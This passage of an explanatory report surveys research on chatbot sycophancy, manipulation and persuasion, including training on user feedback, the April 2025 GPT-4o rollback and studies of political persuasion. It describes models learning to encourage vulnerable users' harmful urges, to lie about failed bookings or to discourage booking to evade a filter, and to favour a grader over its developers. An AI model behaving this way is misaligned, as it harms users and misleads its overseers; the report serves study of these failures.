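For example, suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20 per cent of the time, and raters choose the agreeing reply over the correcting one 60 per cent of the time. If every agreeing reply gets one score and every correcting reply gets another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β. The model then agrees 27 per cent of the time at β = 1, 36 per cent at β = 2 and 56 per cent at β = 4, where the raters' mild preference has made agreement the model's usual response.

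The same formula implies that training reduces agreement with false beliefs if raters prefer corrections, and that it cannot amplify such agreement if the model never agreed in the first place. To find out how often training would favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that did not, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When they then had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose with the number of candidates on those prompts and fell on the others.

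Human feedback teaches models to correct users more often than to flatter them, at least on questions of fact, but it still teaches flattery on a large minority of those questions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) classifies this flattery as reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted, because reward models have trouble distinguishing real help from agreement.

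In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that raters' bias toward validating replies was weaker than usually claimed. In three large sets of human comparisons, they measured how much more often raters preferred the more validating reply than the less validating one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a set from Anthropic, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in a set that sampled raters across five countries. The two replies were most often equally validating, and much of the preference for validation appeared where the user was right and deserved it.

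When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the Chatbot Arena data favoured validation by 23.4 points, while the five-country set leaned slightly the other way. Chatbot Arena's voters judge conversations they started themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this is the worst arrangement, because people who rate answers to their own prompts will tend to reward answers that agree with their mistakes. Ordinary users who click a thumbs-up button are also rating answers to their own prompts.

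### Simulated users, some of them easy to sway

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of where such training can lead. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with ordinary safety training. They had other language models play users with four kinds of request and rate its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, they treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and used the new model for the next round.

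| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip or a table | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky step, such as starting to smoke | A good experience after taking the step | To leave out the drawbacks |
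| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

Within a few rounds, the model was doing things its safety training had almost entirely prevented. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of taking medicines from work and selling them to buy tickets. The trained model called this a temporary loan and advised her on how to avoid being noticed.

The advice setting most closely matches how a chat-only system's text leads to events through its user. The user read the reply, chose whether to act on it, and rated the rest of the conversation based on how things went. Because the risky step always turned out well in the short term, the model received more reward when it made the user more likely to take that step. The booking setting was not strictly chat-only because it involved a tool, but the user saw only the text.

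Users are unlikely to all reward encouragement to gamble, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population. Most users gave sensible ratings, but a few vulnerable ones rewarded harmful encouragement. Each conversation included a short profile that hinted at the type of user, for instance by describing someone as easily convinced. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

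The model could also learn from a cue unrelated to character. In a further test, half the users were vulnerable and the profiles differed only in favourite colour. The model learned to treat people who liked red differently from people who liked blue. When the opening messages didn't differ, it had to rely on how users responded in conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and, by mistake, in 20 per cent of conversations with other users.

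Training on users' ratings is more worrying than training on paid raters' ratings, mainly because a model can learn to tailor its influence to the individual user. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. With a user, it can draw on the conversation and often a stored profile.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total, which hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but it instead learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder for a reviewer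 to object to. For example, it raised doubts about the weather at their destination.

Public tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change in the model's behaviour. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Tests built from typical prompts rarely include the cues that trigger the behaviour.

When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning first, it nearly always justified the harmful reply as being for the user's own good. In some passages it proposed deceiving users for their benefit. These passages do not establish that the model was scheming, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply. Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about intent.

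The experiments show that a simple training method can quickly produce targeted manipulation, and similar results with Google's Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters suggest that the effect isn't limited to one small system. They can't show how often this happens in products, because the researchers chose the 2 per cent figure and wrote the vulnerability into the ratings. The researchers concede that some of their settings are unrealistic, since real booking tools usually work and risky choices often turn out badly. Language models also made nearly all the judgements of harm.

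They didn't test real people, partly for ethical reasons, but they point to a concurrent study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues that did. It found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead annotators about whether answers to factual and coding questions are correct.

### A later test on Meta's users

A Meta team then trained on the reactions of actual users. Users of its chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and do so for about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies to predict these hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts from users. Meta could thus estimate how often users would heart a new model's replies before any of them had seen it.

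The team trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested each on at least a million prompts from the public. The version with a moderate weight received 9.7 per cent more hearts than the one with none, and the version with the heaviest weight received 28 per cent more. Their helpfulness scores, which came from a separate reward model based on paid raters, fell by 4 and 16 per cent.

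The changes were mostly in tone. Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. It also tended to give proper refusals low scores, because people rarely react to a refusal with a heart.

Training also made the models write "bye" more often. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were about twice as likely as average to get one. The share of replies with that word rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.8 per cent in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes repeated it turn after turn when the user had not finished the conversation. Training reinforced the word because it was correlated with hearts, although using it more often was neither more helpful nor very effective at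 influencing users.

Han and colleagues did not look for manipulation of vulnerable users, so their results neither confirm nor refute the simulations on that point. Their results do show, with real readers, that training can raise approval while lowering another measure of usefulness. The researchers also found that new users who gave hearts more readily were more likely to still be using the product in their second week. This is only a correlation, but it gives companies a reason to want the approval anyway.

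### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of this problem in a product with hundreds of millions of users. The company released it over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI said the new version flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably added to the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment separating the causes. In its first statement,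 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the error to "too much" focus on short-term feedback.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small share of users received the new version while others kept the old one, and those who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before release, said that the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to these concerns and released the new version.

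The user trial was a weak check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and user preferences, the same sort of signal that had just been used in training. A model that has become better at winning approval will do well on those measures.

Press accounts are more critical of the company. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a syndicated New York Times report, describes several candidates for the update. Employees called the winner of the user trial "HH", and four of them told the reporters that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder, summarising the same report, adds that the team responsible for the model's behaviour found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management released it anyway to favour engagement. This conflicts with OpenAI's statement that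 its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though in both accounts the company put its usage data ahead of its testers' judgement.

By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about a day, and the episode lasted less than a week.

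In Christiano's terms, this was a short latency, and it supports the claim that developers can correct chat systems quickly. But Altman's case for learning by deployment rests on user feedback, which was also a likely cause of the fault. Developers corrected the fault quickly because the flattery was crude enough for people to notice. An increase in flattery half as large would have passed the same tests and might have gone uncorrected.

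OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It promised to treat behaviour problems, including those involving deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when user trials look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and gave more weight to the expert testers. It planned an optional early trial for some updates and promised to announce even small ones. It admitted that people were increasingly using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and that this had not been a primary focus.

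The company also said it would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would probably help with flattery that users like at first but soon find annoying. It is less clear that it would reduce influence, because a user who has come to depend on a chatbot may report being satisfied for months. If the reports about HH are right, its users were already coming back more often, so a measure based on return visits would have favoured it too.

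### Whom a model learns to please

Users are only one possible source of reward. For programming tasks, developers often use automatic graders, such as software that tests the model's code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether models trained this way come to do what the grader rewards when people want something else.

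When a grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made the grader's and developers' preferences conflict. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. Both copies then faced a programming task that required them to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but that they could finish only by using it.

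The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports the results for versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run, before any safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

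The late version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted. Leadership always wanted the opposite, so the model mostly went against leadership. Its honesty depended on believing that the grader rewarded honesty. The 87 per cent is close to how often it broke the promise before reading any invented documents, so the large change is the drop to 9 per cent.

The pattern also appeared in choices of no moral importance, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the late version sided with the grader against users, leadership or a fictional EU law more often, on average, than the early version did. Its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. In another example, the model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but a stray line in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even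 ones.

The simulations with gullible users needed only selection among random replies, whereas the late o3 version seems to have acquired some representation of what scores it and to adjust its behaviour to that. But the evidence comes from one training run, short programming tasks and artificially implanted beliefs, and the finished o3 had safety training that these versions lacked. Højmark and colleagues did not test ordinary conversation, where they think a model might rely on rules of thumb about satisfying users instead.

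If the result does carry over to chat, a chatbot learns to please whoever scores it, who may not be the person it is talking to. If the tenant rates the reply herself, the chatbot learns to please her at the moment she clicks, whereas if a paid rater scores it, the chatbot learns to please a stranger who will never have to send the letter. Taking the scoring out of users' hands removes the direct reward for influencing them, but the replacement scoring method has to distinguish good advice from pleasant advice.

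Training with automated judges instead of human approval can still increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had language models write scoring rules from 20 values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They trained a small model on these rules, and another on rules that played the same values down, using no human approval in either case. After 1,000 steps, the first agreed inappropriately slightly more often, by about 3 percentage points. When the values were drawn at random, the effect went in either direction.

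### How far training still relies on users' ratings

OpenAI's statements on the April update give no weights for its reward signals, so outsiders cannot tell how much users' clicks shape a current chatbot's manner, but the available reports suggest that their role has been considerable. In *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) write that ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and that OpenAI used their choices to train GPT-4o. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it showed little improvement in internal tests of science or reasoning, so greater ability in those subjects was not the main reason people liked the model more.

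The use of such feedback continued after the rollback. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that it considered some users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it now lets people choose a friendlier or less enthusiastic style. Offering this choice is a more open way to give people what they like than a hidden reward signal, but it also lets a user who is harmed by warmth ask for more of it. Williams and colleagues report that the makers of two companion chatbots, Chai and Replika, have publicly described training on some form of user feedback.

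Automatic graders probably handle a growing share of training as developers focus more on programming and mathematics. They are less useful for tone, tact and personal advice, where no program can check the answer and a person's reaction is often the only evidence. Even a company that removed ratings from training could reintroduce user approval at the last step by building several versions of a model and releasing the one that users return to most.

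## Persuasion through argument and information

A draft that cites a clause in the tenant's lease changes her mind by giving her a reason she can check. Researchers have measured this kind of influence in experiments with tens of thousands of people. They typically instruct a chatbot to argue for a position and compare people's views before and after they talk to it.

### An experiment on 707 political issues

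*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reported three such experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

Each participant rated her agreement, from 0 to 100, with statements about one issue and explained her view in writing. A model instructed to persuade her of a particular position then talked with her for two to ten turns, and she rated the statements again. A control group gave ratings without having a persuasive conversation. A model's effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, which excludes any change caused by answering the questions twice.

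Conversations lasted an average of seven turns and nine minutes. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, moved them by 10.5, xAI's Grok-3 by 9.1, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 8.6. In the average condition, people who initially disagreed with the position moved by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained among people who had talked to GPT-4o.

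The researchers then varied the models and their instructions to find out what made them persuasive.

| Change | Gain in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model, in open models | 2.3 |
| The same method in commercial models | 0.6 |
| OpenAI's own retraining of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.5 |
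| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

The reward model works like the ones that predict approval, except that it predicts changes of opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one most likely to persuade the user. With replies chosen this way, a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the far larger GPT-4o of August 2024.

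Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from text, increased the persuasive effect by up to 51 per cent, and prompting increased it by up to 27 per cent. These percentages are relative increases in the size of the effect, not the share of people persuaded. For instance, the effect was 8.3 points with the plain instruction and 10.6 points with the instruction to use facts, an increase of 27 per cent.

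Model size mattered less. Among models the researchers had trained in the same way, larger ones were more persuasive, but among commercial models they found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness, because differences in post-training outweighed the effect of size. A small group could therefore train a free model to be about as persuasive as a leading company's. A company could also make its chatbot much more persuasive by retraining it without making it larger, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and outsiders cannot see which parts of the retraining had this effect.

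The small gain from personalisation is more surprising, since many people expected AI to persuade by tailoring its arguments to each voter. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the user's initial opinion and her reasons for it, and in some tests also her age, gender, education and politics. Each version increased persuasion by less than a point. This is compatible with the simulations by Williams and colleagues, in which a model learned to single out vulnerable users. Those users rewarded different behaviour from everyone else, whereas a good argument about rail fares probably works similarly on most people.

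### More claims, less accuracy

The persuasive models differed from the others mainly in how many factual claims they made. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation between conditions. Some techniques that psychologists recommend, such as appealing to listeners' moral values or drawing out their views at length first, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

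Hackenburg and colleagues had another model check all 466,769 claims against the web, and compared a sample of its verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81 per cent of the claims as more accurate than not. But the conditions that raised persuasion tended to lower accuracy. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The most persuasive conditions moved opinions by 15.9 points. Conversations in those conditions contained about 22 claims each, of which 30 per cent, or six or seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation.

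The evidence suggests that inaccurate claims did not make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to make facts up, it made somewhat more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no added effect after controlling for the total number of claims. The models probably made inaccurate claims because they were under pressure to produce more claims and ran out of good ones. Readers cannot check 22 claims in nine minutes, so the bad ones persuade about as well as the rest. Training a model to change minds can turn rational persuasion into something closer to manipulation, even if nobody asks it to mislead.

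### Voters in three countries

In the same week, *Nature* published similar experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes the American experiment, in which more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that voters in all three countries moved towards the candidate they liked less. The American shift was much smaller than those on policy in the UK, perhaps because voters already knew a lot about both candidates.

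Facts about policy again worked better than talk about the candidates' personalities. According to a press summary by Nature Asia (2025), models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in every country, despite instructions to be truthful. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) also warn about this difference and suggest that it reflects an imbalance in what the models know. If so, a chatbot told to be honest with everyone could still misinform one side's voters more than the other's.

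### Models against paid human persuaders

A study can exaggerate a model's persuasive advantage over people if the people have no reason to try. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) therefore paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for successful persuasion. The quiz had ten questions with two options each. Most quiz takers had a chat partner, either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who was secretly assigned on each question to argue for the right or wrong answer.

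People who took the quiz alone got 70 per cent of the answers right. Honest help raised this to 78 per cent with a human partner and 82 per cent with Claude. Deception lowered it to 62 per cent with a human partner and 55 per cent with Claude.

This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, since each mistake cost the quiz taker money. But their prediction compares AI with trained people, and these human persuaders were untrained online workers who typed about 14 words per question, while Claude typed about 70. The quiz also asked about trivia, and few people care much about a trivia answer. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test with DeepSeek v3, it was no better than the human persuaders overall, though somewhat better at deceiving. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled earlier comparisons in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large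 Language Models* and found practically no overall difference between models and people, with results that depended on the model, the topic and the design of the conversation.

On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human, but this lead also shrank by about one point with every question. Quiz takers who had spotted one of Claude's false arguments followed it 61 per cent of the time afterwards, compared with 73 per cent for the rest. Spotting a human's false argument made no such difference. People can spot false arguments this way only if they already know some of the answers, which is less likely when they are asking about tenancy law or a diagnosis.

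### What manipulative tactics add

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) set out to measure manipulation separately from persuasion in general, using the definition by El-Sayed and colleagues. They tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between a steady and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two food supplements. The funds and supplements were invented.

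The researchers split participants into three groups. One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions not to deceive. Another talked to a model with the same kind of goal but instructions to use manipulative tactics. The control group turned over static cards with arguments for one side. Because the cards were also one-sided, the comparison measures only what a chatbot adds to the effect of reading one-sided arguments.

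Akbulut and colleagues also counted how many people changed sides, which an average shift in points does not show. The upper half of the table covers only people who initially disagreed with the side the cards or the model argued for.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides: policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides: finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
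| Changed sides: health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money: policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money: finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money: health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Of 1,000 people who start on the other side of a policy question, about 315 would switch after reading the cards and about 457 after talking to the model with a goal, a difference of about 140 people.

The results involving money are weaker. Participants could donate part of a bonus to a campaign group, stake a bonus on their investment plan, or give up a bonus for a trial of the supplement. The chatbot was clearly more effective than the cards only in finance. But people there staked the money on whatever plan they had chosen, so the result partly measures how confident the conversation had made them. The sums were small, at most a few pounds. However, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political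 actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour, including signing real petitions.

Akbulut and colleagues also used a language model to look for eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. The chatbot used at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when given only a goal and told not to deceive. Yet the number of people who changed sides was almost the same in both cases. Instructions to manipulate did help in some other tests, most clearly in health. But participants found the health chatbot repetitive and unhelpful, and its safeguards on medical topics may have held it back when it had only a goal.

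People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it blamed some group of outsiders or cast doubt on institutions and the media. These correlations don't establish what effect the cues had. The model may appeal to fear when a user is already resisting, and heavy-handed tactics may also put people off. Since both versions of the model could argue at length, ordinary argument may have caused most of the belief change in both.

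The count of cues is uncertain. The automatic judge agreed with experts on about 95 per cent of clear examples, but with ordinary raters on only 57 per cent of difficult ones. Searching transcripts for manipulative phrases gives a developer useful information, but it doesn't show how many readers changed their minds.

### Correcting false beliefs

A chatbot that persuades with facts can also correct mistaken beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, which psychologists had thought very hard to change. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) investigates why the conversations had this effect.

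Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. A model condensed this into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a chatbot that responded to their particular reasons. In one experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with a fall of 1.4 points in a control group that talked with the chatbot about something unrelated. Among people who had leaned towards believing their theory, 23.1 per cent of those who discussed it with the chatbot ended up leaning against it, compared with 1.5 per cent of the control group.

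Another experiment changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The unaltered conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points, but the drop was only 3.8 points when the chatbot had to persuade without facts or reasoned argument. No other change made a detectable difference. Belief fell about as much when participants knew that the chatbot was meant to change their minds, when they thought of the exchange as a debate, and when the chatbot's replies were half as long. The tests could have missed small differences but would probably have detected a large one.

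Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that talking with an AI reduces people's belief in conspiracy theories even when they think it is human, so the effect does not depend on deference to a machine.

The evidence is less clear on how much the back-and-forth matters. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Costello and colleagues found that a single message retained about four fifths of the effect, but each message was tailored to its reader and answered the reasons that person had just given. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found neither tailored nor interactive messages clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

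People benefit from a chatbot's arguments only when its facts are right. Liu and colleagues' test of DeepSeek used a quiz that included questions about conspiracy theories and personal finance. When DeepSeek argued for wrong answers, quiz takers' accuracy across the whole quiz fell from 75 to 58 per cent. Whether a chatbot is correcting a false belief or misleading a quiz taker, it supplies confident, relevant detail faster than the person can check it.

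### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Researchers in all these experiments presented people with arguments they might not encounter in ordinary life. Payment is the most obvious difference. Hackenburg and colleagues paid a fixed fee that participants had earned after two turns, but people stayed for seven on average. They were evidently willing to continue a political conversation, though they might not have started one themselves.

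*Just the Facts* largely answers another objection, that ordinary chatbots have no instructions to persuade. A chatbot instructed only to inform people about their conspiracy theory reduced their belief in it by 11.6 points, as much as one instructed to persuade them. A chatbot that just answers a question can therefore change a reader's beliefs about as much as one instructed to persuade.

Distrust of a source also makes it less persuasive, but does not remove the effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a 2026 experiment, people discussed economic misconceptions with ChatGPT, and it persuaded them less when they saw it as politically biased. Costello and colleagues likewise found smaller effects among people with little trust in AI, but even those people's belief in their conspiracy theories fell by more than ten points.

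The most serious objection is that few people discuss politics with a chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. Elections or voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude, and in about one conversation in 10,000 the user asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

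To test what this means for persuasion, Velez and colleagues built a chatbot with web search and most other features of a commercial assistant. 3,160 registered voters used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening. The researchers chose this issue because few people hold firm views on it and it fits easily into talk about jobs and money. Other participants used the ordinary version, and some of those had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

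The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's attitudes differ). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot question. The open conversation would move a net 210 of 1,000 voters to the side it argued for. Eight weeks of covert persuasion would move about 10, too few to distinguish from zero in this experiment.

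Part of the reason is that the arguments seldom arrived. After five weeks only a third of the users in the covert group had seen basic income mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. Even then, 40 per cent never encountered it. The secret instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who did was roughly

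0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only a fifth of 0.36, so rarity accounts for a factor of about two, leaving a factor of five to explain. The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Their effect had also had time to fade, while the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. If 40 per cent of the open conversation's effect survived a month, as in the British study, it would still be about 0.14, twice the covert figure. Fading seems to explain part of the gap, and the weakness of a passing remark probably explains most of the rest.

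Users in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than other participants did and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they sent roughly as many messages. If a company made its chatbot argue harder, it would presumably persuade more users but also annoy more of them.

This is the best evidence so far about ordinary use, and it suggests that laboratory studies overstate how much a company could sway an electorate by quietly changing its chatbot's instructions. The researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and picked an issue on which opinions are easy to move, so a real campaign on abortion or immigration might achieve less. But they also kept the chatbot's arguments restrained and changed only its instructions. A company could also train a model to persuade, which might have a larger effect. Velez and colleagues add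 that even small effects could matter in a close election.

The experiment also included a smaller test in which the subject did come up. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to favour it for some users and to be balanced for the rest. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore work reasonably well once the user is discussing the subject. Users usually don't discuss politics with the chatbot, but the tenant raises the subject of her deposit herself because she is about to act.

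## Sycophancy and the strengthening of existing beliefs

In the persuasion experiments, researchers picked a position and the chatbot argued for it. A sycophantic chatbot makes the user surer of what she already believes, without anyone having to pick a position. If the tenant suspects that her landlord kept the deposit to punish her for complaining about the boiler, the chatbot agrees that the timing looks suspicious. If the landlord describes the same dispute, it agrees with him that some tenants complain for tactical reasons.

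When two users with opposing views each become more certain after talking to a sycophantic AI, their average opinion can stay the same. An experiment that compared only average opinions would then find no effect, so studies of sycophancy have to measure how sure people are or what they intend to do next.

### Evidence chosen to fit a guess

A chatbot can strengthen a user's mistaken belief using only true examples, if it selects ones that fit the belief. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. They showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to guess the rule. The rule was any three even numbers, but a natural guess is "goes up by two". An AI agent then supplied another sequence that obeyed the rule, and participants guessed again. Each time, they rated from 0 to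 100 how likely their guess was to be right.

Someone who has guessed "goes up by two" learns nothing from the sequence 8, 10, 12, which fits the guess, but learns from 2, 8, 14 that the guess is wrong.

| How the agent chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |
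| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Ordinary GPT-5.1 had about the same effect as an agent instructed to confirm people's guesses. Another version was instructed to praise participants and make them feel clever, with no guidance on sequences, and 11.8 per cent of its users found the rule. The choice of examples seems to have done more harm than the praise did.

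Random sequences made people far less confident, which was mostly appropriate, since seven in ten of them still had the wrong rule. They were also the most likely to leave before giving a final rating, with about 16 per cent doing so, compared with under 2 per cent of those whose agent confirmed their guesses. A company that judged the agents by completion rate would have preferred the one that confirmed people's guesses to the one that taught them most.

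### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal advice, which often carries more emotional weight than a number puzzle and usually has no right answer that anyone can look up. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and several open ones, between March and August 2025. They released a preprint in October 2025, and *Science* published the paper in March 2026.

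The researchers began with 3,027 requests for advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. The human respondents endorsed what the asker had done or planned in 39 per cent of cases, while the models did so in about 87 per cent on average, a difference of 48 percentage points. The paper's summary says that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", which is easy to misread as a relative increase and therefore a much smaller gap.

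These rates include only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, which for the median model were 885 of the 3,027 replies. The rest were neutral or endorsed the action only implicitly, for instance by helping with it without comment. Cheng and colleagues report that the gap remains when they count those replies in other ways.

Cheng and colleagues also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the top comment said yes, so the human rate of siding with the poster was zero by design. The models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time, and the results were similar when the researchers used judgements from paid online workers. But the models had to choose between two verdicts, so random answers would have sided with about half of the posters. The test doesn't separate flattery from poor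 judgement nearly as well as the advice questions do.

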